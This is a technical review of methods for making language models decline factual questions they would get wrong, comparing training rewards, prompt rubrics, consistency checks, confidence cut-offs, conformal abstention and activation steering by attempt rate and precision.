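Nobody forced the trained models to answer the questions they had declined, so their needless abstentions can only be estimated, roughly, by comparison with the models trained with the binary reward. If the models trained with the three-way reward could have given as many right answers as the binary-reward models, about 9% of Llama's abstentions and 16% of Qwen's were needless.

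Training used only CRAG questions, but the behaviour carried over to others. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, Llama's share of wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its share of right answers stayed at about 44%.

These results are good evidence that the three-way reward made the models better at choosing what to answer, but they don't show that the models gained new information about what they know. The released models may already have had an unused signal of this kind, and a stricter threshold on it might have achieved part of the gain.

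Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The next results are for Llama on CRAG with web pages supplied. The rewards determine the thresholds.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Attempt rate | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 84.6% | 57.7% | 68.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 76.0% | 56.6% | 74.5% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 50.5% | 76.2% |

Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.5 led the model to attempt 9.7 fewer questions per 100 and give 6.1 fewer right answers. If its other answers stayed the same, 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right. They were therefore worth giving if an answer needs a 50% chance of being right, but not if it needs 75%. The reward seems to set how far the model trades attempt rate for precision.

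In another test, Wei, Yang and colleagues gave the model a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions they had labelled unknown before training. The attempt rate stayed at about 76%, but precision fell from 74.5% to 71.4%. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model improved.

The grader used in training also affects the attempt rate. When the researchers replaced the language model that judged the replies with a simple rule-based program, the trained model attempted only 3.6% of the questions and got none right. Such a program probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, so answering earns less reward on average than declining.

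### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can also have the model answer every question and reward it for stating how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the stated confidence between 0 and 1:

- reward = z − (s − z)²

A right answer given with 80% confidence earns a reward of 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64, but a wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the average reward is highest, at q², when the stated confidence equals q. The model therefore does best to give its most likely answer and state its true chance of being right. Because this average is never below zero, the model has no reason to abstain.

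Without the first term, a model could earn a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. The AUROC figures are for the model's stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance. The six other tests include SimpleQA as well as maths and science questions.

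| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.68 |

All three models are supposed to answer every question, so their attempt rate is 100% and their precision equals their accuracy. At this attempt rate, RLCR didn't improve precision on HotpotQA. Precision should rise if a program withholds the answers with low stated confidence, because the RLCR model's confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.69. The confidence percentages from the model rewarded for correctness predict it no better than chance. RLCR therefore improves the trade-off between attempt rate and precision without adding knowledge, at least on HotpotQA.

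The model rewarded for correctness already had some information about whether its answers were right. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer gave an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On the other tests, the AUROC from this probability was only 0.60, and separate classifiers did no better. RLCR seems to have taught the model to state information it already had on familiar questions, and to judge its answers better on unfamiliar ones.

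Wei, Yang and colleagues correctly object that even a well-calibrated model makes errors if it always answers. But the developer can choose a confidence threshold for each use after training, whereas the three-way reward builds in a threshold of 50%.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning models work through a question in writing before they answer. Developers usually train them by rewarding only correct answers, which should discourage abstention. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that reasoning training weakened abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, which developers explicitly train these models on.

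SimpleQA's 2024 results point the other way, because the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined far more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini had declined as often as o1-mini, its precision would have been about 9% if it declined at random and 12% if it declined only questions it would have got wrong. o1-mini's precision was 11.3%, so it wasn't merely answering fewer questions.

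The two benchmarks test different kinds of abstention. Every SimpleQA question is supposed to have an answer, so a model should abstain only if it lacks the fact. AbstentionBench includes questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer, where the model has to detect the problem. Reasoning could help a model check its memory but also make it more likely to try to answer a defective question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved but often fail to abstain explicitly. The 24% figure measures abstention rather than precision, so it doesn't show whether the models also became worse at choosing which ordinary factual questions to answer.

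The experiments with binary and three-way rewards suggest that the reward affects abstention more than reasoning does. With the same models and questions, one reward removed abstention and the other increased it. Results for newer reasoning models fit this explanation. On SimpleQA, o4-mini declined almost no questions and GPT-5-mini declined most of them. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the new guesses were right, compared with 43% of its original answers. The two models may differ in many ways besides their rewards, but GPT-5-mini's results are clear evidence that a reasoning model can decline often and mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

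## Changing the instructions or comparing repeated answers

Users can change a model's attempt rate without retraining it, either by telling it to guess or to be careful, or by asking the same question several times and discarding answers that disagree. Both methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on models whose parameters are private. An instruction still leaves the model to determine which questions it declines, whereas comparing repeated answers makes this depend on whether they agree.

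### Stating the scoring rule and checking a second answer

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested both methods on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In one condition, the models saw only the question. In three others, they also saw an open rubric that gave 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, equivalent to an error penalty of 1, 3 or 9. In the last, the rubric gave credit only for correct answers and included an instruction to always make a best guess.

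Each model answered every question twice in each condition. The unaided score is the average over the two answers. For the consistency check, the same model then read both answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, the check returned the first answer; otherwise it returned "I don't know". When the rubric set no penalty, abstaining could only lose points, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

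The table gives the average score per question, where p is the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Model | No rubric, p = 0 | No rubric, p = 1 | Rubric stated, p = 0 | Rubric stated, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
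| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The two columns without a rubric show the same answers scored in two ways. The score at p = 0 is the accuracy, and subtracting the score at p = 1 from it gives the share of wrong answers. The next table gives the resulting counts per 100 questions, which rounding could shift by a point or two.

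| Model, no rubric | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 72% |
| with check | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 53% |
| with check | 42 | 14 | 44 | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 51% |
| with check | 36 | 15 | 49 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 55% |
| with check | 34 | 20 | 46 | 63% |

The check removed 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's 28 wrong answers, but also 10 of its 71 right ones. Accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but the score with a point deducted for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52, so a developer would adopt the check only if they penalize errors enough. For Gemini 3 Pro, the penalty must be more than about half a point per wrong answer. A smaller penalty is enough for the other three models.

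The check raised precision by 8 to 22 points, whereas withholding answers at random would have left it unchanged. Only about 19% to 34% of the withheld answers were right, so disagreement between two answers is a useful sign of error. But about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 still passed the check, as did two thirds of those from Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had already declined a third of the questions, which may have removed the errors that a second answer would most easily expose.

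Stating the rubric also helped without the check. At p = 1, it raised the unaided scores by 3 points per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for GPT-5, 20 for Grok 4 and 7 for Opus 4.5. For Grok 4 and Opus 4.5, this matched the gain from the check alone, and it required one extra sentence instead of a second answer and a comparison. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check alone helped more than the rubric alone. All four models scored highest with both.

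With a rubric, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero the check never abstains, so it gained its one or two points by choosing between two answers. A developer who knew that only accuracy counted could do the same with ordinary questions. The experiment therefore mainly demonstrates the incentives that open rubrics create.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, even though they were given a rubric showing the credit for abstaining. They would have scored higher by declining every question. In all cases but one, the models abstained more when the credit for abstaining was higher, but they still answered too often.

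Gemini 3 Pro's results show the possible gain. When its two answers to each question were compared, without the rubric, it gave 61 right and 9 wrong answers per 100 questions, which would score about +34 at p = 3. The comparison found most of its errors, but stating the threshold in the prompt didn't make it withhold enough of them.

Kalai and colleagues ran the models in February 2026 at default settings and don't present the results as a controlled comparison between them. The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5, so it's unclear which version produced the GPT-5 rows. According to the guide, the experiments cost $2,779 in total. Two answers and a comparison cost about four cents per question with Gemini 3 Pro and less than one cent with Opus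 4.5.

### How many right answers the models had withheld

Telling models to guess also gives an estimate of how often they decline questions they could have answered correctly. The instruction barely changed the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which had each declined at most 7% of the questions without it. Opus 4.5 had declined 33%, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess.

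If Opus 4.5 then attempted every question and still got right the ones it had got right before, its 33 new attempts added 9 right answers. It could therefore have correctly answered about 27% of the questions it had declined (25% to 30%, allowing for rounding). By comparison, 55% of the answers it had volunteered were right. If it had declined questions at random, it could have correctly answered about 46% of them, which is its accuracy on the whole test when guessing. Opus 4.5 was therefore declining harder questions than average.

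Whether Opus 4.5 should have answered these questions depends on p, the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing added 9 right answers and about 24 wrong ones, so it raises the score only if p is less than about 0.38 points. At p = 1, guessing would lower the score from +7 to −8 per 100 questions.

Kalai and colleagues gave the same instruction to GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. GPT-5-mini, too, had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. o4-mini had already attempted almost every question, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 20.2%. This small drop shows that answers change somewhat between runs or prompts, so the assumption behind these estimates is only roughly true.

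### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model that abstains more after reading a rubric may have compared its chance of being right with the threshold, or it may have reacted to the mere mention of abstaining. Moon separated these explanations by giving small open models the rubric from the *Nature* article at different thresholds, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

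The table shows the share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained. The first row averages the 12 versions in the main experiment, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The next two rows show released models from that group, and the last two show larger models from other families.

| Model | Rubric only: none | 50% | 90% | With the extra line: no rubric | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
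| Average of 12 | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 6% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had little effect. With the extra line, average abstention changed by less than one point. Without it, abstention fell by about five points, although the rubric calls for more abstention at a higher threshold.

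Models that already decline 93% of questions have little room to decline more, so the flat averages could partly reflect a ceiling. But Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room, and their abstention rose by only about three points. The extra line may also have made the models treat nearly every answer as less than 50% likely to be right. Their behaviour would then be consistent, but their estimates would be far too pessimistic. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and it got 32% of those right when told never to abstain.

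Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rubric produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking for a short reply lowered the rate to 9%, while permitting the model to abstain, with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Expressing the rubric in terms of lost points made little difference, and Kalai and colleagues found the same in a small test.

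Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure shouldn't answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. With the rubric alone, the 12 versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst did so on 40.1%. Moon notes that a stated threshold could change how sure a model is, so not every reversal is a failure to follow the rubric.

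One cause of these failures could be that the models poorly estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure of response to the threshold, where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two of the four model families, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability. But the OLMo 3 versions mostly accepted the stated probability and still barely responded to the threshold, so poor estimates can't be the whole explanation.

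Models that could apply the rule didn't always use it, either. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, yet the threshold hardly affected how often they declined real questions.

The models in the *Nature* experiment are far more capable, and most of them abstained more as the threshold rose. Their results are the better guide to current systems, but large models can still respond to a threshold without following it closely. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. Anyone who adds an instruction to abstain should therefore test several thresholds, because a single high abstention rate could come from the wording alone.

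### Asking for confidence and applying a cut-off

Instead, a program can ask the model for an answer and a confidence figure, and withhold the answer if the figure is below a cut-off. The attempt rate can then never rise as the cut-off gets stricter, and the user can change the cut-off without changing the prompt. This method requires one extra question per answer. Models also usually overstate their confidence, so a cut-off of 75% on the raw figure rarely gives answers that are each at least 75% likely to be right.

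Moon tested a version of this method. After a forced answer, the program asked the same model in a new chat whether that answer was correct, and read the probabilities the model assigned to the two options. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, so the program has to ask the model to state a percentage instead. The program then used questions with known answers to fit a curve from the model's stated probability to its actual accuracy, and corrected the figures with that curve.

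The table compares this cut-off with the rubric plus the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions. Scores are per 100 questions, at the penalty that matches each threshold.

| Threshold | Attempt rate: instruction | Attempt rate: cut-off | Precision: instruction | Precision: cut-off | Score: instruction | Score: cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (p = 1) | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +5 | +18 |
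| 75% (p = 3) | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +3 | +5 |
| 90% (p = 9) | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −5 | +1 |

The cut-off was clearly better at the 50% threshold, where the instruction made the models far too cautious. The difference at 75% could be due to chance. The difference at 90% was larger, but both scores were close to zero, which a model would get by always abstaining. Keeping every right answer and withholding every wrong one would have scored about 47 at each threshold, so even the corrected figures separated right from wrong answers only moderately well.

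The gain at 50% came mainly from answering more questions. When Moon made the program answer exactly as many questions as the instructed models did, the answers it chose were not clearly more accurate than theirs. The models seem to have picked their few attempts about as well as the program could, but they failed to match the number of attempts to the threshold.

These results also make the cut-off look better than it is, because Moon fitted the correction on questions from the same test. The correction sometimes failed badly when it was fitted on one set of questions and applied to another. At the 75% threshold, models using a correction curve fitted on TriviaQA, a trivia set, answered 29% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They scored 28 points per 100 questions lower than with the plain instruction, and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.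 A curve fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA made the models abstain too often, but they still scored higher than with the plain instruction at the 50% threshold.

The correction also needs a fair number of examples with known answers. For OLMo 3 at the 75% threshold, the cut-off scored −4 per 100 questions with 100 of these examples, +2 with 200 and +4 with 2,540. It scored −89 without any correction.

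Confidence may not be the best rating to ask a model for when predicting its errors. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate each of their answers from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. Over 38 kinds of task, the best single rating predicted errors with an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did. This comparison favours the alternatives because it selects the best rating for each model after the results are known. Effort was most informative for reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best for tasks that depend on recall, so a test of factual questions has less to gain from asking about effort.

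### Comparing more than two answers

Comparing only two answers gives a crude measure of consistency. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time and its other answers never match each other. Two independent answers then agree 81% of the time, so a check that requires agreement withholds this fairly stable answer about one time in five. If the model gives its most common answer only half the time, the check still lets that answer through 25% of the time.

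Comparing more answers makes the decision more consistent. If a program samples ten answers and requires at least seven to match, it accepts the stable answer 99% of the time and the unstable one 17% of the time. This requires generating ten answers instead of two and deciding which of them mean the same thing.

In the test by Wei and colleagues, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was right. For a model like that, a program could compare the frequency directly with the threshold for any wrong-answer penalty, though it would still miss errors that the model repeats every time.

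### Setting the cut-off to limit errors

A developer may care less about a penalty than about keeping wrong answers below a fixed rate. Conformal abstention is a method for setting the cut-off to meet that limit. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied it to language models in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations via conformal abstention* (2024), which Kalai and colleagues cite as related to their own consistency check.

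The procedure, in its simplest form, needs a confidence score of any kind and n questions with known answers:

1. The program records the model's answer and confidence score for each of the n questions.
2. For each possible cut-off, it counts the wrong answers that the model would still give. Call this number E.
3. It picks the most permissive cut-off for which (E + 1) / (n + 1) is no greater than α, the highest acceptable rate of wrong answers.

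With 499 questions and a limit of 5%, the program can allow at most 24 wrong answers, because (24 + 1) / (499 + 1) is 5%. Adding one to E, the number of wrong answers, allows for the chance that the next answer is wrong. If new questions come from the same source as the 499, the expected share of them answered wrongly is also at most 5%.

This limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so it doesn't determine precision. A model that attempts 50% of the questions and gets 5% of the total wrong has a precision of 90%. If it attempts only 10% and still gets 5% of the total wrong, its precision is 50%. The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, but the cut-off is then stricter, and the model declines many questions that it could have answered correctly. The method sets the balance between attempt rate and precision, but it can't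 improve precision at a given attempt rate.

The guarantee also holds only on average, and only while new questions resemble the old ones. Moon's cut-off wasn't conformal, but it was fitted on TriviaQA and failed on PopQA, and that kind of change in questions would void the guarantee. A developer whose users start asking about more obscure subjects would need to refit the cut-off on new questions with known answers.

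### Combining an instruction with a check

Instructions and checks lead to different mistakes, so using both might catch more errors. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tried this on three older OpenAI models, with 50 questions that came with a text. The text contained the answer to only ten. The correct response to the other 40 was to abstain, because the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or because the prompt called for a confident answer that the text couldn't support.

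The check gave each answer three scores between 0 and 1, for agreement among three replies, similarity to the model's reply to a reworded question, and the share of the answer's words that appeared in the supplied text. It blocked the answer if the average score was below 0.45. The combined system abstained if the instructed model abstained or the check blocked the answer.

| Method | GPT-4o: right decision | GPT-4o: answered when it should have abstained | GPT-3.5-turbo: right decision | GPT-3.5-turbo: answered when it should have abstained or answered wrongly |
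|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Instruction | 98% | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Check | 82% | 18% | 76% | 24% |
| Both | 98% | 0% | 96% | 4% |

The instruction alone made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each over-cautious on one of the ten answerable questions. The check never blocked an answerable question, but it missed 70% of the cases where two sources contradicted each other. The models picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, in words that matched the text, so all three scores looked good.

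The figures give little support for Hintsanen's conclusion that the two methods work best together. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the combined system had the same results as the instruction alone, including the one needless refusal. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it did better than the instruction alone by one question out of 50.

The difference was much larger in a second test, which used 100 TruthfulQA questions and no supplied text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 questions with the instruction and on all 100 with the check. But this test counts every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, and the check's third score is automatically zero when there is no text. The check blocked at least 98% of each model's answers, whether or not the model knew them. It may suit a system that should answer only from supplied documents, but on a test of stored knowledge such as SimpleQA, it would bring the attempt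 rate close to zero.

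## Changing the model's internal state while it answers

Anyone who has a model's parameters can change the numbers it computes while it answers. This can make the model decline nearly every question or almost none. Such a change improves the model's choice of which questions to answer only if precision is higher than a simple confidence cut-off would give at the same attempt rate. Few studies report the counts needed to check this.

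### How activation steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations, which later layers read and add to. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. Activation steering changes these numbers in four steps:

1. A researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as questions about invented novels and questions about real ones.
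2. The model reads each prompt, and a program records the activations of the last token at one layer.
3. The program averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction.
4. When the model answers a new question, the program adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at that layer.

If x stands for the activations, r for the direction scaled to length 1 and m for the strength, then:

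- new activations = x + m × r

For example, suppose each token had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for invented novels and (1, 1) for real ones. The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Steering with m = 4 adds 4 to the first number and doesn't change the second. A negative m lowers the first number instead.

Itai and colleagues used 64 of their matched pairs of questions to build two directions for Qwen3-4B, one from ambiguous and clear questions and the other from invented and real subjects. They tested the directions on 128 other pairs. Adding either direction at the middle layers made the model abstain more often on the questions where it should, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often on them. Random directions had no consistent effect. In one example, the model originally gave 1940 as the year of a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance,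 although the question didn't identify the bill. After steering, it asked which bill the user meant.

But adding the directions also made the model abstain more on clear questions about real things. The study's grader recorded only whether the model abstained, so we can't tell whether precision rose. At double the main steering strength, more than 10% of replies broke down, for example into repetition. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions about invented subjects too, so a direction built for one cause of abstention can affect another.

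### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the part of a model that indicates whether it can recall facts about a name. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

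They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features separate the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine", so they aren't specific to one kind of name.

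Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features on 100 questions about unknown names:

- Adding the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%.
- Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced them. In one example, the model then invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.
- Altering the model's weights so that it could no longer use the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals.

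The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All 100 questions were about unknown names, so near-total refusal doesn't show that the feature makes a model decline selectively. Adding the feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The steering was also strong, about twice the size of the activations.

Adding the unknown-name feature makes the model less likely to answer, but it may also interfere with recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, carry facts linked to a name to the point where the answer begins. Adding the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names. A confidence cut-off avoids this risk because it only withholds answers.

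*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests how such features might control abstention in Claude. As Itai and colleagues summarise the paper, a circuit makes Claude decline by default, and features for known names suppress this circuit and let it answer. If they suppress the circuit by mistake, Claude makes something up. Lindsey and colleagues produced both refusals and false answers by intervening on the circuit.

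This mechanism could explain why models answer wrongly about familiar subjects. A model may have learned a lot about the Netherlands and Argentina football teams but not who scored in a particular match. If the familiar names switch off the default, the model will answer anyway. SimpleQA has many questions of this type, so recognising names probably isn't enough to do well on it.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors more directly, by comparing Gemma 2B's activations just before it gave right and wrong answers. The best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model's activations therefore help predict its errors, but they may do so no better than ordinary confidence. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the probability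 that a different model assigned to its own answers reached an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA.

### Detecting an invented name without declining

A model's activations can show that a name is unfamiliar even when the model makes up an answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier that read the model's activations perfectly separated the invented places and people from real ones. But when the researchers steered the model using the difference between the average activations for invented and real names, it refused less often and made up more answers.

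A direction taken from the model's output weights worked better. These weights turn activations into scores for the next token, and the direction favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Adding it cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions about things that don't exist, and the model refused none of the 50 questions about real things.

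Rotating this direction by 15 degrees towards one that makes words such as "cannot" more likely worked even better. On a harder set of questions, the model refused 73% of those with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented names, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It also refused one of the 55 questions about real things (1.8%).

This is much more selective than a general increase in refusals, but the test is easier than SimpleQA because all the questions that called for a refusal were about things that don't exist. The questions about real things included 20 on obscure facts, such as the capital of Nauru. If the model doesn't know such a fact, it should refuse, so we can't tell whether a low refusal rate on these questions is good without knowing how many of its answers were right.

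Galeone and colleagues also multiplied a sparse-autoencoder feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 and saw no change in refusals. When Ferrando and colleagues added such a feature in the same model, it refused almost every time. The results don't contradict each other, because the features came from different layers and the steering methods differed. But they show that what a feature detects is a poor guide to the effect of steering with it.

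### What steering does to precision

If steering raises the model's tendency to decline by the same amount on every question, the model first stops answering the questions it was already closest to declining. This has the same effect as a stricter cut-off on its existing tendency to decline, so it only moves the model along its trade-off curve between attempt rate and precision. Real steering affects some questions more than others, so it could give higher or lower precision at the same attempt rate.

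In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful test because they report both attempt rate and precision. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones with one right and three wrong options, plus a fifth for abstaining. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

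The steering direction came from comparing 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with 25 on which its preference was weak. The model was then steered at layers 30 to 40 on 500 other questions. The steering changed the activations by at most 6% of their usual size.

This table shows the strongest steering in each direction. The unsteered results come from a set of 1,000 questions that includes these 500. The counts for the steered model follow from its attempt rate and precision.

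| Gemma 3 27B | Attempt rate | Correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards declining | 33.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Not steered | 72.8% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 57.1% |
| Steered towards answering | 93.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |
| No option to abstain | 100% | 55.1% | 44.9% | 55.1% |

(The paper also gives an unsteered precision of 60.5% at an attempt rate of 68.8%, which contradicts its own counts.)

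Steering changed the attempt rate by almost 60 points but precision by only 5.5. If Gemma had answered a random third of the questions, its precision would have been about 55%, four points lower than with steering. This gap could be due to chance, because the steered model attempted an average of only about 168 of the 500 questions per layer.

Most of the right answers that steering removed were therefore lost needlessly. Gemma got 55.1% of the questions right when it had to answer and 19.8% when steered towards declining. If the 55.1% also holds for the 500 questions, about 53% of its abstentions were on questions it would have got right, compared with 55% if it had declined at random.

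Steering Gemma towards declining does not help under most scoring rules either. It gives the best score in the table only if the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 1.2 and 1.5 points. The unsteered model does better at lower penalties, and a model that declined every question would do better at higher ones.

A simple cut-off on the probability Gemma gave its chosen option would probably have worked better than steering. The paper gives two AUROC figures for how well this probability separates right answers from wrong ones, 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that kept 33.5% of the answers would have a precision of about 85% with the higher figure or 66% with the lower one, compared with 59.2% for steering.

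This may be because Kumaran and colleagues built the direction using only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. The direction therefore reflects how readily Gemma answers rather than whether its answers are right, which suited their test of whether confidence drives abstention. Another direction might do better on precision, but the gain may be small, because a classifier they trained on Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

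They attribute 67% of steering's effect to a change in confidence, which they calculate as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Because Gemma always picked the most probable option, this is close to measuring the decision itself. The experiment clearly shows that the direction controls how often Gemma abstains, but it shows less clearly that this happens by changing its estimate of how likely it is to be right.

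A separate result suggests that models don't use their best information when they decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked four models to state their confidence in their answers. In all four, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the model's answer probabilities. Yet stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at predicting which answers were right.

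### Steering towards right answers

Steering can also aim to replace wrong answers with right ones, which would raise precision without lowering the attempt rate. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) is an early example that tested this approach on the open models LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. The method uses the model's activations on questions with answers that people have labelled true or false to find attention heads and directions related to truth. It then shifts the activations of those heads along those directions while the model writes.

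Judging a steering method requires both of TruthfulQA's scores, truthfulness and informativeness. Steering that mostly produces replies such as "I have no comment" will raise truthfulness and lower informativeness, while steering that brings out facts the model already has should raise the share of answers that are both true and informative.

Steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. *HACK* (2025) separates errors a model makes despite knowing the answer from errors due to ignorance. On questions from Natural Questions, steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model corrected up to 33% of the errors made despite knowing the answer and almost none of those due to ignorance. The 33% is the best result from a search over many settings with one random seed, so it's probably optimistic.

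The side effects also depended on which part of the model was steered. Steering the residual stream, the running total that all the layers add to, reduced the model's factual accuracy enough to cancel the benefit. Counting only the repaired errors would miss this loss, so evaluators should also count the right answers that steering turns into wrong ones or abstentions.

### Steering only some questions

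One way to avoid needless abstentions is to steer only when the question seems to need it. Two methods do this for models that answer questions about images. *Dr. No* (2026) warns that steering every input equally can make a model refuse more in general and lose accuracy on answerable questions. One version of its method therefore averages the activity of a few features linked to abstention and sets the steering strength from that average. When the features show little or no activity, it steers weakly or not at all.

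*AmbiSteer* (2026) uses a classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions. Without it, steering could make the model ask for clarification when the question is clear, or refer to things that aren't in the image.

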